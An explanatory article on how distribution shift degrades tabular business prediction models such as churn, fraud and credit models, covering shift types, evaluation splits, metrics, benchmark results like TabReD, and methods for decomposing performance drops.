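# Robustness of tabular prediction models under distribution shift: how it is measured and what improves it

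## Distribution shift and how it reaches a business prediction model

Distribution shift, which statisticians also call dataset shift, is a difference between the data an organisation trains a prediction model on and the data it later applies the model to. It concerns anyone who forecasts individual outcomes from past records, such as retailers predicting which customers will stop buying, banks estimating which borrowers will default, and card issuers looking for fraudulent payments. A model can do well in every test before launch and noticeably worse a year later, even if its code hasn't changed. The Covid-19 pandemic exposed this problem at many firms at once. When the Bank of England surveyed 32 UK banks in August 2020, over a third reported that the pandemic had hurt their machine-learning models' performance, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model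 limits*.

Most business prediction models are tabular, meaning that they use data arranged in a table. Each row is one case, such as a customer or a loan. The columns hold the case's features, such as age or the number of orders in the past month, and its outcome, usually yes or no. The model takes the features of a new row and returns a score, which users normally read as the probability of a yes.

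### From training to the first known outcomes

Suppose a retailer wants to predict which customers will stop buying, known as churn. Its analysts fit a model to past records of customers whose later behaviour they know. They may use a neural network, which passes the features through successive layers of weighted sums. They may instead use gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees (short sequences of yes-or-no questions about the features), each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are common implementations of boosted trees. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) still described boosted trees as the state of the art on many tabular tasks.

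Whichever model they choose, the fitting normally follows a principle called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Take n training rows with features xᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, and a loss L that grows as a prediction moves away from the true outcome. ERM picks the model f with the smallest average loss on those rows:

(1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Statisticians call rows independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if they are drawn independently from a single distribution P. As the number of such rows grows, a given model's average loss on them approaches its expected loss under P. If future rows also come from P, the model has the same expected loss in use. The convergence is a theorem, but it is an assumption that future rows will come from P. If they come from another distribution Q, the model's expected loss in use is its expected loss under Q, and collecting ten times as many rows from P does nothing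 to close the gap between the expected losses under P and Q.

The analysts then validate the finished model by scoring old rows they held back and comparing the scores with the known outcomes. A common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random customer who churned gets a higher score than a random customer who stayed. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so it stays the same if every predicted probability is halved. It also stays the same if churners become twice as common, as long as the distribution of scores within each group doesn't change.

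Analysts usually choose the held-back rows at random. These rows come from the same months, shops and campaigns as the training rows, so the test cannot show how later changes affect the model. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this a central criticism of current practice in their *Information Systems Research* commentary, *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*. They argue that ERM and random splits both rest on the i.i.d. assumption, so testing on a random split cannot reveal when that assumption fails.

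After deployment, the model scores new customers and the firm acts on the scores, for instance by sending vouchers to those most likely to leave, before anyone knows whether the scores are right. The time between a prediction and when its true outcome (the "label") is known is called the label delay, and it varies enormously between tasks. The grocery delivery service Instacart predicts whether a store will have an item in stock, which a shopper can check at the shelf. Fortune (2020) reported that from mid-March 2020 the accuracy of a metric for how many items shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%, which alerted engineers that the model needed retraining. A firm that defines churn over a year gets no such early signal about its churn model. A lender may never learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid a loan.

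### Covariate, label and concept shift

The statement that "the data have changed" is too vague to act on. Write X for the features and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, for example how many customers are young or new. P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome for a customer with given features, which the model is trained to estimate. In the second form, P(Y) is the overall frequency of the outcome, and P(X|Y) is the mix of inputs among churners or among non-churners. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' answers, derives three types of shift from these factors. The types predate that study, and *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled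 Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) credits Moreno-Torres and colleagues with the unifying taxonomy, published in 2012.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Predicting Practically?* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a retailer that has sold mainly in cities and expands into the countryside, where the population may be older. A 60-year-old with three orders is as likely to churn as before, but there are more such customers. A model that had learned P(Y|X) perfectly would still predict the correct probabilities. Real models only approximate P(Y|X), and ERM makes them most accurate where training rows were plentiful, so a model trained on few 60-year-olds may predict poorly for them. Even a perfect model's AUROC can fall if the new mix of customers is more uniform, because similar customers are harder to rank.

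In label shift, by contrast, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, if 1% of card payments are fraudulent, and a foreign address appears in 40% of fraudulent payments and 4% of honest ones, then a payment with a foreign address has about a 9% probability of being fraudulent. If a criminal group triples the fraud rate to 3% without changing its methods, that probability rises to about 24%. A model trained on the old data will badly understate the risk, but it will rank payments as well as before, so its AUROC will not change. Label shift in this example also changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), since the share of payments with a foreign address rises from 4.4% to 5.1% and those payments are more likely to be fraudulent.

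Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y|X). In its pure form, P(X) stays fixed, unlike in the fraud example. After a flood, for example, a lender might receive the same kinds of application as before, but from people whose ability to repay has changed. Concept shift does the most direct damage of the three types because the relation the model learned no longer holds. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) isolates this effect in an artificial experiment that permuted the outcome classes of test rows from a credit-default dataset without changing the inputs. Accuracy fell by 66.5 percentage points. Such a complete reversal is unlikely in practice, but the experiment shows that a model can fail almost entirely while its inputs look normal.

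Names for the types of shift vary. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that researchers who work on data streams often use "concept drift" for any change.

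A more serious difficulty is that the pure types are idealisations. Gardner and colleagues hold that in almost all real-world scenarios a shift is an "unknown mixture of all three". Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought some of the more complicated changes were rarer, and possibly impossible to handle. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms* disputes that they are rarer, because moving all the data points in one direction can be enough to produce such a change. For example, if inflation makes every basket cost 10% more and customers otherwise behave as before, the distribution of basket values changes, and so does the meaning of a $55 basket, which now belongs to the sort of customer who used to spend $50. The pure types remain useful because each justifies a different remedy, but a firm that wrongly assumes one of them may correct for a change that did not happen.

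### A churn model that missed a campaign

The 2026 commentary by Duan and colleagues describes an unusually well-documented case in which a large US e-commerce company wanted to predict whether a new customer would churn. The table has 368 features per customer, in seven categories: demographics, transactions, product choice, messaging, acquisition channel, engagement and satisfaction. All of them describe the 30 days after the customer's first purchase. A customer counts as churned if they buy nothing more in the following 365 days.

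The company built its model in September 2013. A customer's outcome was known only about a year after their first purchase, so the training data stopped at September 2012. In October 2012 the company launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, its first of that kind; no earlier offer had exceeded a 20% discount. Because of the label delay, the training data included no customers who first bought after the promotion began.

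| First purchase | Promotions | Outcome known in September 2013? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2012 | discounts of 20% or less | yes | training data |
| October 2012–September 2013 | from the campaign's launch onwards | no | excluded |
| October 2013–February 2014 | a year or more after the launch | no | customers to score |

The company was hardly ignorant of its own campaign. It had almost a year of customers acquired since the launch and could see what they had clicked on and bought. What it lacked was their outcomes, without which ERM has nothing to fit. Nor could the analysts simply have labelled these customers early. A returning customer reveals herself on the day she buys again, whereas a churned one is only certain at the end of the window, so a half-finished year makes churn look more common than it is. (Strictly, 30 days plus 365 makes the delay about thirteen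 months, and the last of the training customers would have had no final outcome until late October 2013. The published dates round this to a year.)

A neural network reached an AUROC of 0.729 on customers from before the campaign and 0.676 on those from after it. XGBoost fell from 0.736 to 0.686. Duan and colleagues describe both as drops of about 7%, which is correct as a proportion of the original score but understates the loss, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The neural network lost 23% of its margin above 0.5, and XGBoost lost 21%. The two models are built very differently but fell by nearly the same amount, which suggests that the cause was in the data. A change in the churn rate cannot be the whole explanation, because pure label shift does not change AUROC.

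The commentary illustrates covariate shift with a t-SNE plot of customers from before and after the campaign. This technique draws data with many features on a plane so that similar rows land close together. The two groups formed clouds with little overlap, which supports the claim that the customers differed. The plot doesn't show how much they differed, because distances between clouds in a t-SNE plot are not reliable measurements.

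Duan and colleagues found evidence of concept shift by training one model on the old customers and another on the new ones, then computing SHAP values for both. A SHAP value is the upward or downward contribution to an individual prediction that the method credits to one feature. The feature `maxOfferFullPriceDiscount_email` records the largest full-price discount that a customer received by email. Higher values went with more churn in the old data but less in the new data. Duan and colleagues suggest that big discounts were once a sign of disengagement and later began to keep customers. A model trained on the old data would have raised the churn scores of customers whom the discounts were now helping to retain.

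That explanation is plausible, but P(Y|X) may not have changed. The old offers stopped at 20%, and "buy one, get two free" amounts to two thirds off if the three items cost the same. Churn may always have risen with discounts up to 20%, and it might always have fallen with much larger ones if the company had tried them. In that case, the company had moved into a range of X that its training data did not contain. SHAP values from two separately trained models can't be used to tell which explanation is right, particularly when the two groups of customers overlap so little, but the practical result for the old model is equally bad either way.

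It is also less certain than the commentary implies that this one promotion was responsible. In their 2025 preprint on the same data, Duan and colleagues write of "a series of marketing campaigns" during the gap. They count 580,418 training customers and 101,868 later ones, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop, but the season might be part of it: the training data contain nobody who first bought in October, November or December. Monthly scores in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* allow a rough check. The neural network scored 0.631, 0.668 and 0.617 in those three months of 2013. It then scored 0.639 in January 2014 and 0.666 in February, two months that the training data did cover, so the holiday season alone does not account for the loss. (The six monthly scores average 0.659, somewhat below the 0.676 of the before-and-after comparison, and one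 should not lean on the second decimal.)

The monthly table starts with September 2013, although the text of the commentary says the model was in use only from October, and September differs from the other months. The old model's AUROC that month was 0.733, slightly above the 0.729 it had achieved on customers from before the campaign, so a comparison with its past performance shows no loss. But the preprint reports that a second network, trained on customers from the new period, reached about 0.80 for the same month. September's customers were evidently easier to rank than the earlier ones, and the old model scored about 0.07 lower than a model trained on current data could have.

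## Measuring how much performance is lost

In September 2013 the old churn model looked good compared with its own past results but poor compared with a newer model. Any claim that a model has lost performance requires a comparison like one of these. The size of the loss depends on the reference, the test rows and the measure, so two analysts can disagree about the same model even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

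### The shift gap

The usual reference is the model's own performance on familiar data. Gardner and colleagues define the shift gap of a fixed model f as

Δ = Acc(f, D_out) − Acc(f, D_in)

Acc is accuracy, the share of rows the model classifies correctly, though any other performance measure can replace it. D_in contains in-distribution rows, which come from the same source as the training data, and D_out contains out-of-distribution rows, which come from a different source. A negative gap means that accuracy is lower on D_out than on D_in. The model must not have trained on any of these rows. Models tend to do better on rows they were trained on, so including training rows in D_in would mix the effect of overfitting with the effect of the shift.

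TableShift, the benchmark that Gardner and colleagues built, has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. For each task they calculated the gap of the best tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model. It ranged from −1.25 percentage points, for predicting incomes in unfamiliar regions, to −34.49 points, for predicting whether students at unfamiliar schools would answer the next question correctly. For the repayment of home-equity loans it was −22.58 points. These numbers are not typical of prediction tasks in general, because Gardner and colleagues only admitted tasks on which good models had a statistically significant gap. (One task looks borderline. The gap for predicting who votes is −2.58 points with a standard error of 1.6 points.)

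A model with a small gap can still perform poorly. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 80% on familiar data and 72% on new data, while model B has 70% and 69%. B's gap is an eighth of A's, but A is more accurate on both. A model that scores customers at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on any data, so it has no gap. In TableShift, methods designed for robustness tended to shrink the gap by lowering in-distribution accuracy rather than raising out-of-distribution accuracy. A firm choosing a model for new data should therefore compare the models' performance on that data. The gap is useful for showing how much the test before launch would have overestimated that performance.

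### Choosing test rows that match the intended use

A test predicts future performance only if its rows differ from the training rows in roughly the way future rows will. Analysts can choose the test rows at random, by time, or by group. In a temporal split, every test row is later than every training row. In a grouped split, the test rows belong to groups, such as customers or hospitals, that are absent from the training data.

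The right split depends on the prediction task as well as the data. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces the BeyondArena benchmark, gives the example of two people who use the same card transactions. One wants to find past fraud to investigate. The transactions she scores come from the same historical pool as her training data, so a random split imitates her task, and a temporal split would make her model look worse than it is. The other wants to stop fraudulent payments as they arrive. He needs a temporal split because he will always score payments that are later than his training data. The argument for the random split assumes that the transactions with known outcomes resemble the rest. If investigators only looked at suspicious ones, a random split of their cases would be misleading too.

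A random split makes the test too easy for a model that will be used to predict future data, because the model can learn about the period it is tested on. In house-price prediction, for example, a random split puts some of a month's sales in the training data and others in the test data. A flexible model can learn that month's price level from the training sales and apply it to the test sales. In real use, the model has to predict next month's prices before any of that month's sales have happened.

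Grouped data have a similar problem. If a customer has 20 rows and 15 of them are in the training data, the model may match the remaining rows to that customer by postcode, age and device, and repeat the earlier outcome. This is legitimate if the firm will mostly score existing customers, but the test result is weak evidence of how well the model predicts for new ones. On two grouped datasets, *Beyond IID* compared how models ranked under an appropriate split and under a random one. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.49 and 0.60. Ignoring ties, about a quarter of the pairs of models changed order on the first dataset and a fifth on the second.

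A temporal split can leave the same customers in both the training and test sets, and a grouped split can do the same with months. To estimate how a model will perform on next year's new customers, a retailer needs test rows that are later than the training rows and come from customers who don't appear in the training data.

A temporal split also has to account for label delay. If outcomes take a year to arrive, a model launched in January cannot have learned from customers who joined in December, so a test that trains on data up to 31 December and scores January's customers is too easy. The training data must leave out every row whose outcome the analysts would not have known at launch, which in the churn case meant almost a full year of customers.

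Researchers often cannot test how a model handles changes over time because the dataset lacks timestamps. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 datasets from academic benchmarks of tabular models. Eleven had some form of leakage, such as near-duplicate rows or an unsuitable split, which can let a model use information it would not have in practice. Among the datasets without serious defects, 53 might contain changes over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for them.

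### Testing over successive periods

A single temporal split measures performance over only one period. A rolling test uses several cut-off dates, each time training on the data before the date and testing on the period after it. *Beyond IID* moves the cut-off backwards from the most recent period and discards any split that leaves less than half of the data for training. Because a rolling test fits a new model at each date, it measures how well a firm would do if it retrained regularly. To measure how a model's performance changes over time without retraining, analysts have to train it once and test it on each later period.

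Summarising the results by their mean can hide a bad month. The old churn model's monthly AUROCs average 0.659, but December's was 0.617. The worst period's score is noisy, especially if the periods are short, and it tends to fall as the test includes more periods.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, also measure volatility, the average change from one period to the next:

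V = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ₌₂ᵀ (|Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁| + |Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁|)

Aₜ is the AUROC in period t, Cₜ is the calibration error (how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies), and T is the number of periods. The churn model's average monthly change in AUROC alone is 0.048. The formula counts improvements as well as losses, so Rahman and Tabassum also use a "downside" version that counts only steps where performance got worse.

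Volatility has the same weakness as the shift gap, because a consistently bad model scores well on it. Rahman and Tabassum tested models on loans issued in each year from 2010 to 2018. A model trained once, on loans from before 2010, and a model retrained every year had nearly the same volatility (0.032 and 0.031), but the retrained model had a higher mean AUROC (0.661 versus 0.608).

None of these summaries separates a model that has become stale from a task that has become harder. For that, analysts can train a fresh model on recent data and test both models on the same new rows. Write A_old(0) for the old model's AUROC at launch, and A_old(t) and A_new(t) for the two models' AUROCs in period t. Then

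A_old(t) − A_old(0) = [A_old(t) − A_new(t)] + [A_new(t) − A_old(0)]

The first bracket estimates staleness, and the second estimates how much easier or harder the task has become. For the churn model in September 2013, the total change was 0.733 − 0.729 = +0.004, with about −0.067 from staleness and +0.071 from customers who were easier to rank.

In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) use this comparison to define a task as non-stationary if a historical model is no longer optimal for it. A definition based on falling performance would miss cases like September's. They applied their definition to 1,010 tasks, made from 242 health outcomes between 2015 and 2020, and concluded that non-stationarity was widespread.

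Rubachev and colleagues describe a similar pattern in loan-default data, where a model's error rate fell as the test period moved further from the training data. They suggest that the outcomes had become less noisy, and argue that a model trained on data from the later period would have done even better. A fall in the default rate could also lower the error rate, since even a model that predicts no defaults makes fewer errors when defaults are rarer.

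The fresh model is an imperfect reference. If it has few recent rows to learn from, it will do worse than a good current model could, and the comparison will understate the old model's staleness. The comparison will overstate staleness if the fresh model has more features or better tuning than the old one. The fresh model must also be tested on rows it has not trained on. Because its training needs recent outcomes, a firm with a long label delay can usually make this comparison only in retrospect.

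### What different measures pick up

Consider a churn model that flags customers as likely to leave. Its sensitivity, the share of churners it flags, is 0.60, and its specificity, the share of loyal customers it leaves unflagged, is 0.95. Suppose both stay fixed while the churn rate (the base rate) rises from 10% to 30%. For 1,000 customers, the results are as follows.

| | 10% churn | 30% churn |
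|---|---|---|
| Churners flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Churners missed | 40 | 120 |
| Loyal customers flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Loyal customers left unflagged | 855 | 665 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| Precision (share of flagged customers who churn) | 57% | 84% |
| Accuracy of predicting that nobody churns | 90% | 70% |

Accuracy falls by seven points and precision rises by 27, although the model is exactly as good at telling churners from loyal customers as it was before. With π for the base rate, the formulas show why:

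accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity)]

This model is better at recognising loyal customers than churners, so its accuracy falls when there are more churners. Its precision rises, however, so a manager who saw only one of the two metrics might order a retraining or conclude that the model had improved, depending on which it was. The last row of the table compares the model with the rule that nobody churns. The model barely beats this rule at 10% churn but beats it by 14.5 points at 30%.

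TableShift measures the shift gap as the difference between a model's accuracy on data from the training distribution and its accuracy on shifted data. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between the size of this gap and the size of the label shift, which is the change in the outcome's frequency. The four tasks with the largest label shifts also have the four largest gaps. Part of this correlation may arise because accuracy can change with the outcome's frequency even when a model ranks cases equally well. The tasks also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from the correlation how large that part is.

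AUROC avoids this problem because it measures only ranking. It also needs no cut-off, which is why *Beyond IID* prefers it to accuracy for yes-or-no outcomes. But it averages over the whole ranking, so it may be a poor guide for a retailer that can afford to contact only the 2% of customers with the highest scores.

Log loss assesses the probabilities themselves. For a predicted probability p and an outcome y, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, it is

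−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A prediction of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.11 if the outcome is yes and 2.30 if it is no. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. But its level also depends on the base rate. A forecaster who gives every customer the correct average churn rate has a log loss of 0.33 when that rate is 10% and 0.61 when it is 30%. Comparisons between periods should therefore include the improvement over this simple forecast as well as the raw value.

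A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, for example if 20% of the customers to whom it gives a 20% probability do churn. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Analysts sort the n test rows into bins by predicted probability and compute

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

where n_b is the number of rows in bin b, p̄_b is their average predicted probability and ȳ_b is the share with a positive outcome. Good calibration is not enough by itself. The forecaster who gives everyone the average churn rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two customers apart. Conversely, a model can rank well and still state poor probabilities. When *Beyond IID* adjusted models' probabilities after training, log loss on tasks with more than two possible outcomes improved for most of them, and only two of the 11 models did worse.

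Calibration matters most when a firm bases decisions on the probabilities. In the earlier fraud example, the fraud rate tripled, and the true probability of fraud for a payment with a foreign address rose from about 9% to 24%. Suppose that reviewing a payment costs $15 and always prevents a fraud that would have cost $100. A review is worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above 15%. The old model still predicts 9%, so the bank reviews none of these payments and misses an average net saving of $9 on each. The average log loss on these payments is 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a model that predicts 24%.

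The business cost is the measure closest to what the firm cares about, but it depends on the cut-off and on estimates of what each error costs. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to the model. If each missed churner costs the retailer $100 and each needless voucher costs $10, the errors in the table above cost $4,450 per 1,000 customers at 10% churn and $12,350 at 30%. The increase is a real loss to the retailer, but a new model with the same sensitivity and specificity would not reduce it. It therefore makes sense to report the cost together with AUROC and a measure of calibration, and to compare it with the cost of a newly trained model's errors on the same customers.

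### Uncertainty when rows are not independent

Test results are estimates, and their uncertainty depends on how many independent observations the test set contains. An accuracy of p measured on n independent rows has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For example, an accuracy of 85% on 10,000 such rows has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.7 percentage points.

Suppose those rows come from 500 customers with 20 rows each. If the model gets one of a customer's rows wrong, it will probably get others wrong too. When each customer has m rows and the errors on any two of those rows have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 4.8 and the interval widens to about ±1.5 points, as if the test had roughly 2,100 independent rows. A loss of one point would look statistically significant under the first calculation but not under the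 second.

The bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty of a performance measure without a formula, even when several rows come from the same customer. It draws many samples from the test data with replacement, recomputes the measure on each and uses the spread of the results as the estimate. Analysts should draw whole customers, so that each customer's rows stay together. When they compare two models on the same rows, they should compute the difference in scores within each sample. Difficult customers lower both scores, so the difference is often more certain than either score.

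Rows from the same month or year also share influences, such as a promotion or a rise in unemployment. Resampling whole periods accounts for this, but datasets rarely cover many periods. Rahman and Tabassum resampled their nine years this way as an exploratory check. Their 95% interval for the volatility of the model trained once runs from 0.033 to 0.078, which excludes their estimate of 0.032, probably because volatility depends on the order of the years and simple resampling scrambles it. Resampling runs of consecutive years would preserve more of the order, but nine years contain few separate runs.

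Even a correct confidence interval describes only the kind of shift in the test data. A million loans from one recession allow a precise estimate of a model's performance in that recession, but not of how much its performance would vary across recessions.

### What time-based tests changed in TabReD

TabReD shows how much the choice of split can affect a comparison of models. Rubachev and colleagues assembled eight datasets with timestamps and many features, four from Kaggle competitions and four from production systems at a large technology company.

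| Dataset | What the model predicts | Rows used | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesite Insurance | whether a customer accepts an insurance plan | 260,000 | 299 |
| Ecom Offers | whether a customer redeems an offer | 160,000 | 119 |
| HomeCredit Default | whether a borrower defaults | 381,000 | 696 |
| Sberbank Housing | sale price of a property | 28,000 | 392 |
| Cooking Time | time a restaurant needs for an order | 319,000 | 192 |
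| Delivery ETA | arrival time of a grocery order | 350,000 | 223 |
| Maps Routing | travel time by car | 279,000 | 986 |
| Weather | temperature | 423,000 | 103 |

The first three tasks have yes-or-no outcomes, which Rubachev and colleagues scored by AUROC. The others have numerical outcomes, which they scored by root mean squared error. In the standard test, the training rows come first in time, then the validation rows (used to choose settings and decide when to stop training), then the test rows. For comparison, Rubachev and colleagues made random splits of the same sizes. They also repeated the time-based test with only the 20 most important features.

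The results are each method's average percentage improvement over a plain neural network. One method turns each numerical feature into a vector ("embeddings") before the network processes it. Another averages several networks, and a third trains for longer on altered copies of the rows. TabR, a retrieval model, looks up similar training rows for each prediction. The first column of results comes from an older academic benchmark with different datasets.

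| Method | Older benchmark | TabReD, random splits | TabReD, time-based splits | TabReD, time-based, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | +2.21% | +2.02% | +0.91% | +0.97% |
| Network with embeddings | +1.68% | +0.47% | +0.61% | +0.69% |
| Average of several networks | +0.68% | +0.28% | +0.67% | +0.52% |
| Longer training on altered rows | +1.30% | −0.47% | −1.98% | −0.13% |
| TabR | +1.34% | +0.60% | −2.78% | +1.09% |

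XGBoost's lead over the plain network was less than half as large under time-based splits as under random ones. TabR was slightly better than the plain network under random splits but clearly worse under time-based ones. Averaging networks and adding embeddings helped under both kinds of split. A researcher who used only random splits would have overestimated XGBoost's lead and might have recommended TabR for use on future data.

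Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may benefit from time-based leakage in random splits, and that retrieval works less well when old rows are a poor guide to new ones. But in the last column, TabR beat the plain network with 20 features even though the split was still time-based, so the large number of features must also be part of TabR's difficulty. Discarding the other features still made the plain network 5.65% worse. With only eight datasets, a single one can determine the average, and TabR's improvement under random splits came mostly from the weather dataset.

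These differences are not shift gaps, because the random and time-based tests use different training rows as well as different test rows and so compare two separately trained models. The percentages also show only how each method did relative to the plain network. Rubachev and colleagues repeated each test with 15 random seeds, which shows how much the results vary with the randomness of training but not how they would vary in another test period. An earlier version of *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by using three time-based splits taken from a sliding window and three matching random splits. XGBoost's lead was smaller on the later data in that version too.

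*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) found that TabReD's ranking of methods depended partly on how it split the data before the test period. TabReD used the most recent of these rows for validation, so no model trained on them. Cai and Ye kept the same test rows but chose the validation rows at random from the whole period before the test, which let the models train on recent data. The results of 11 methods improved by 2.17% on average, more than most of the differences between methods in the table above. The plain network gained 4.30%, XGBoost 1.79% and TabR 2.00%. ModernNCA, another retrieval model, gained 2.53% and reached an average rank of 4.75 among the 11 methods, but TabR remained near the bottom at 8.0.

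To isolate the cause, Cai and Ye compared two splits with identical validation and test rows, one of which used training rows closer to the test period. The more recent training rows improved three methods by an average of 1.62%. However, choosing validation rows at random increased the spread of results between repeated runs by 154% on average, mainly because of very large increases for LightGBM and XGBoost. Cai and Ye therefore propose training on the latest rows and validating on earlier ones, which gave an average improvement of 2.18%, nearly the same as with random selection, and increased the spread by only 17%.

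These results show that a time-based benchmark can understate how well a method would perform if a firm trained it on all the data it had. How much of that improvement a firm could get depends on how long its labels take to arrive. The results do not justify using a random test split, because every test row in the experiments was later than every training row.

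## Separating the causes of a performance drop

On average, the models tested on TabReD did better with recent training rows, but that result does not explain why the older rows were less useful. The mix of cases may have changed over time, or the relation between inputs and outcome, or both. Old records are still useful for training if only the mix has changed, but they can make predictions worse if the relation has. A model trained on recent data can do better than the old one in either case, so comparing the two does not identify the cause.

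### One drop with two valid answers

Suppose a retailer's churn model misclassifies 10% of the customers in segment A and 30% of those in segment B. Segment A makes up 80% of customers, so the overall error rate is 14%. A year later, the segments are the same size and the error rate in segment B has risen to 40%, which brings the overall rate to 25%. To divide the 11-point rise between the two changes, an analyst has to work out what the overall rate would have been if only the customer mix or only the error rates within segments had changed.

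| | Segment A | Segment B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix, old error rates | 80% × 10% | 20% × 30% | 14% |
| New mix, old error rates | 50% × 10% | 50% × 30% | 20% |
| Old mix, new error rates | 80% × 10% | 20% × 40% | 16% |
| New mix, new error rates | 50% × 10% | 50% × 40% | 25% |

If an analyst changes the mix first, the overall error rate goes from 14% to 20% and then to 25%, so 6 points are attributed to the mix and 5 to the relation. If the analyst changes the segment error rates first, it goes from 14% to 16% and then to 25%, so 2 points are attributed to the relation and 9 to the mix. The answers differ by 3 points because segment B's share grew by 30 percentage points while its error rate grew by 10, and 30% of 10 points is 3 points. Those 3 points exist only because both the mix and the relation changed, so they cannot be assigned to one of them, however much data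 is available.

For a general version, write P for the old distribution and Q for the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss on old and new cases with inputs x. Changing the mix first gives

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_Q[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_Q[R_Q − R_P]

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses this order. The order measures the effect of the changed relation on current customers, whom the firm has to serve, but it requires an estimate of how well the model would have done on them under the old relation. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) averages the results over all orders instead of choosing one, a rule known as the Shapley value. In the example, the average is 7.5 points for the mix and 3.5 for the relation. This average is a convention for dividing the disputed 3 points, and a manager would learn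 more from seeing the results of both orders.

### Comparing two populations on the inputs they share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure the changed relation only on inputs that are common in both the old and the new data. (This is not the Cai of Cai and Ye.) Their procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the model's average loss on held-out old rows and on new rows with known outcomes.
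2. Pool the inputs of both sets and train a second classifier to predict whether a row is new. Let π be the probability it gives for a row, and α the share of new rows in the pool.
3. Weight each old row by π/D and each new row by (1 − π)/D, where D = (1 − α)π + α(1 − π).
4. Compute the weighted average loss of the old rows, and that of the new rows.
5. Subtract each average from the next in this sequence: unweighted old, weighted old, weighted new, unweighted new.

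If the pool contains equal numbers of old and new rows, D is always ½. Each row then gets more weight the more it resembles rows from the other set. The weights give both sets the same input density, proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the old and new input densities.

In the two-segment example, this shared mix is 68% segment A and 32% segment B. The model's error on it is 16.3% at the old rates and 19.5% at the new ones. The 11-point rise therefore splits into 2.3 points from moving to the shared mix, 3.2 from the changed relation and 5.5 from moving on to the new mix. Defining the shared mix by the smaller of the two densities would attribute 2.9 points to the changed relation instead of 3.2. Cai and colleagues found that such choices rarely changed their qualitative conclusions.

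The first term is large if the new data contain more of the familiar cases that the model already predicted poorly. The third is large if the model predicts poorly on cases that were rare or absent in the old data. To test the method, Cai and colleagues predicted employment from 2018 US census data under three shifts they constructed. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with standard errors.

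| Training data and test data | Familiar but harder cases | Changed relation | Cases rare in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, then Maryland, without education | 0.8 ± 0.7 | 6.3 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 0.7 |
| Only people up to 25, then all ages | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.4 | 17.2 ± 0.3 |
| Too many people up to 25, then all ages | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 0.3 ± 1.0 | 5.2 ± 0.6 |

The method gave the intended answer each time. In the first test, people in Maryland were on average better educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. The model had no column for education, so the difference in education appeared as a changed relation between the features and employment. With that column, at least part of it would have counted as a changed mix of people. Whether a shift is a covariate shift or a concept shift therefore depends on what the firm records. Similarly, the error rate in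 segment B might have risen because the segment now contains more of some unrecorded, less predictable type of customer.

The second test shows what happens without overlap. The training data contained nobody over 25, so there is no way to check whether the relation between features and outcome has changed for older people. The method assigns the whole performance drop on them to the third term either way. Cai and colleagues count that term as an effect of the mix, but in such cases it shows only that the model performs badly on a group missing from its training data.

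Their statistical guarantees assume that π stays away from 0 and 1, and they state that the decomposition is invalid if the two populations share no inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined whenever the two sets of possible inputs differ, and proposes a replacement that analysts can estimate from finite samples.

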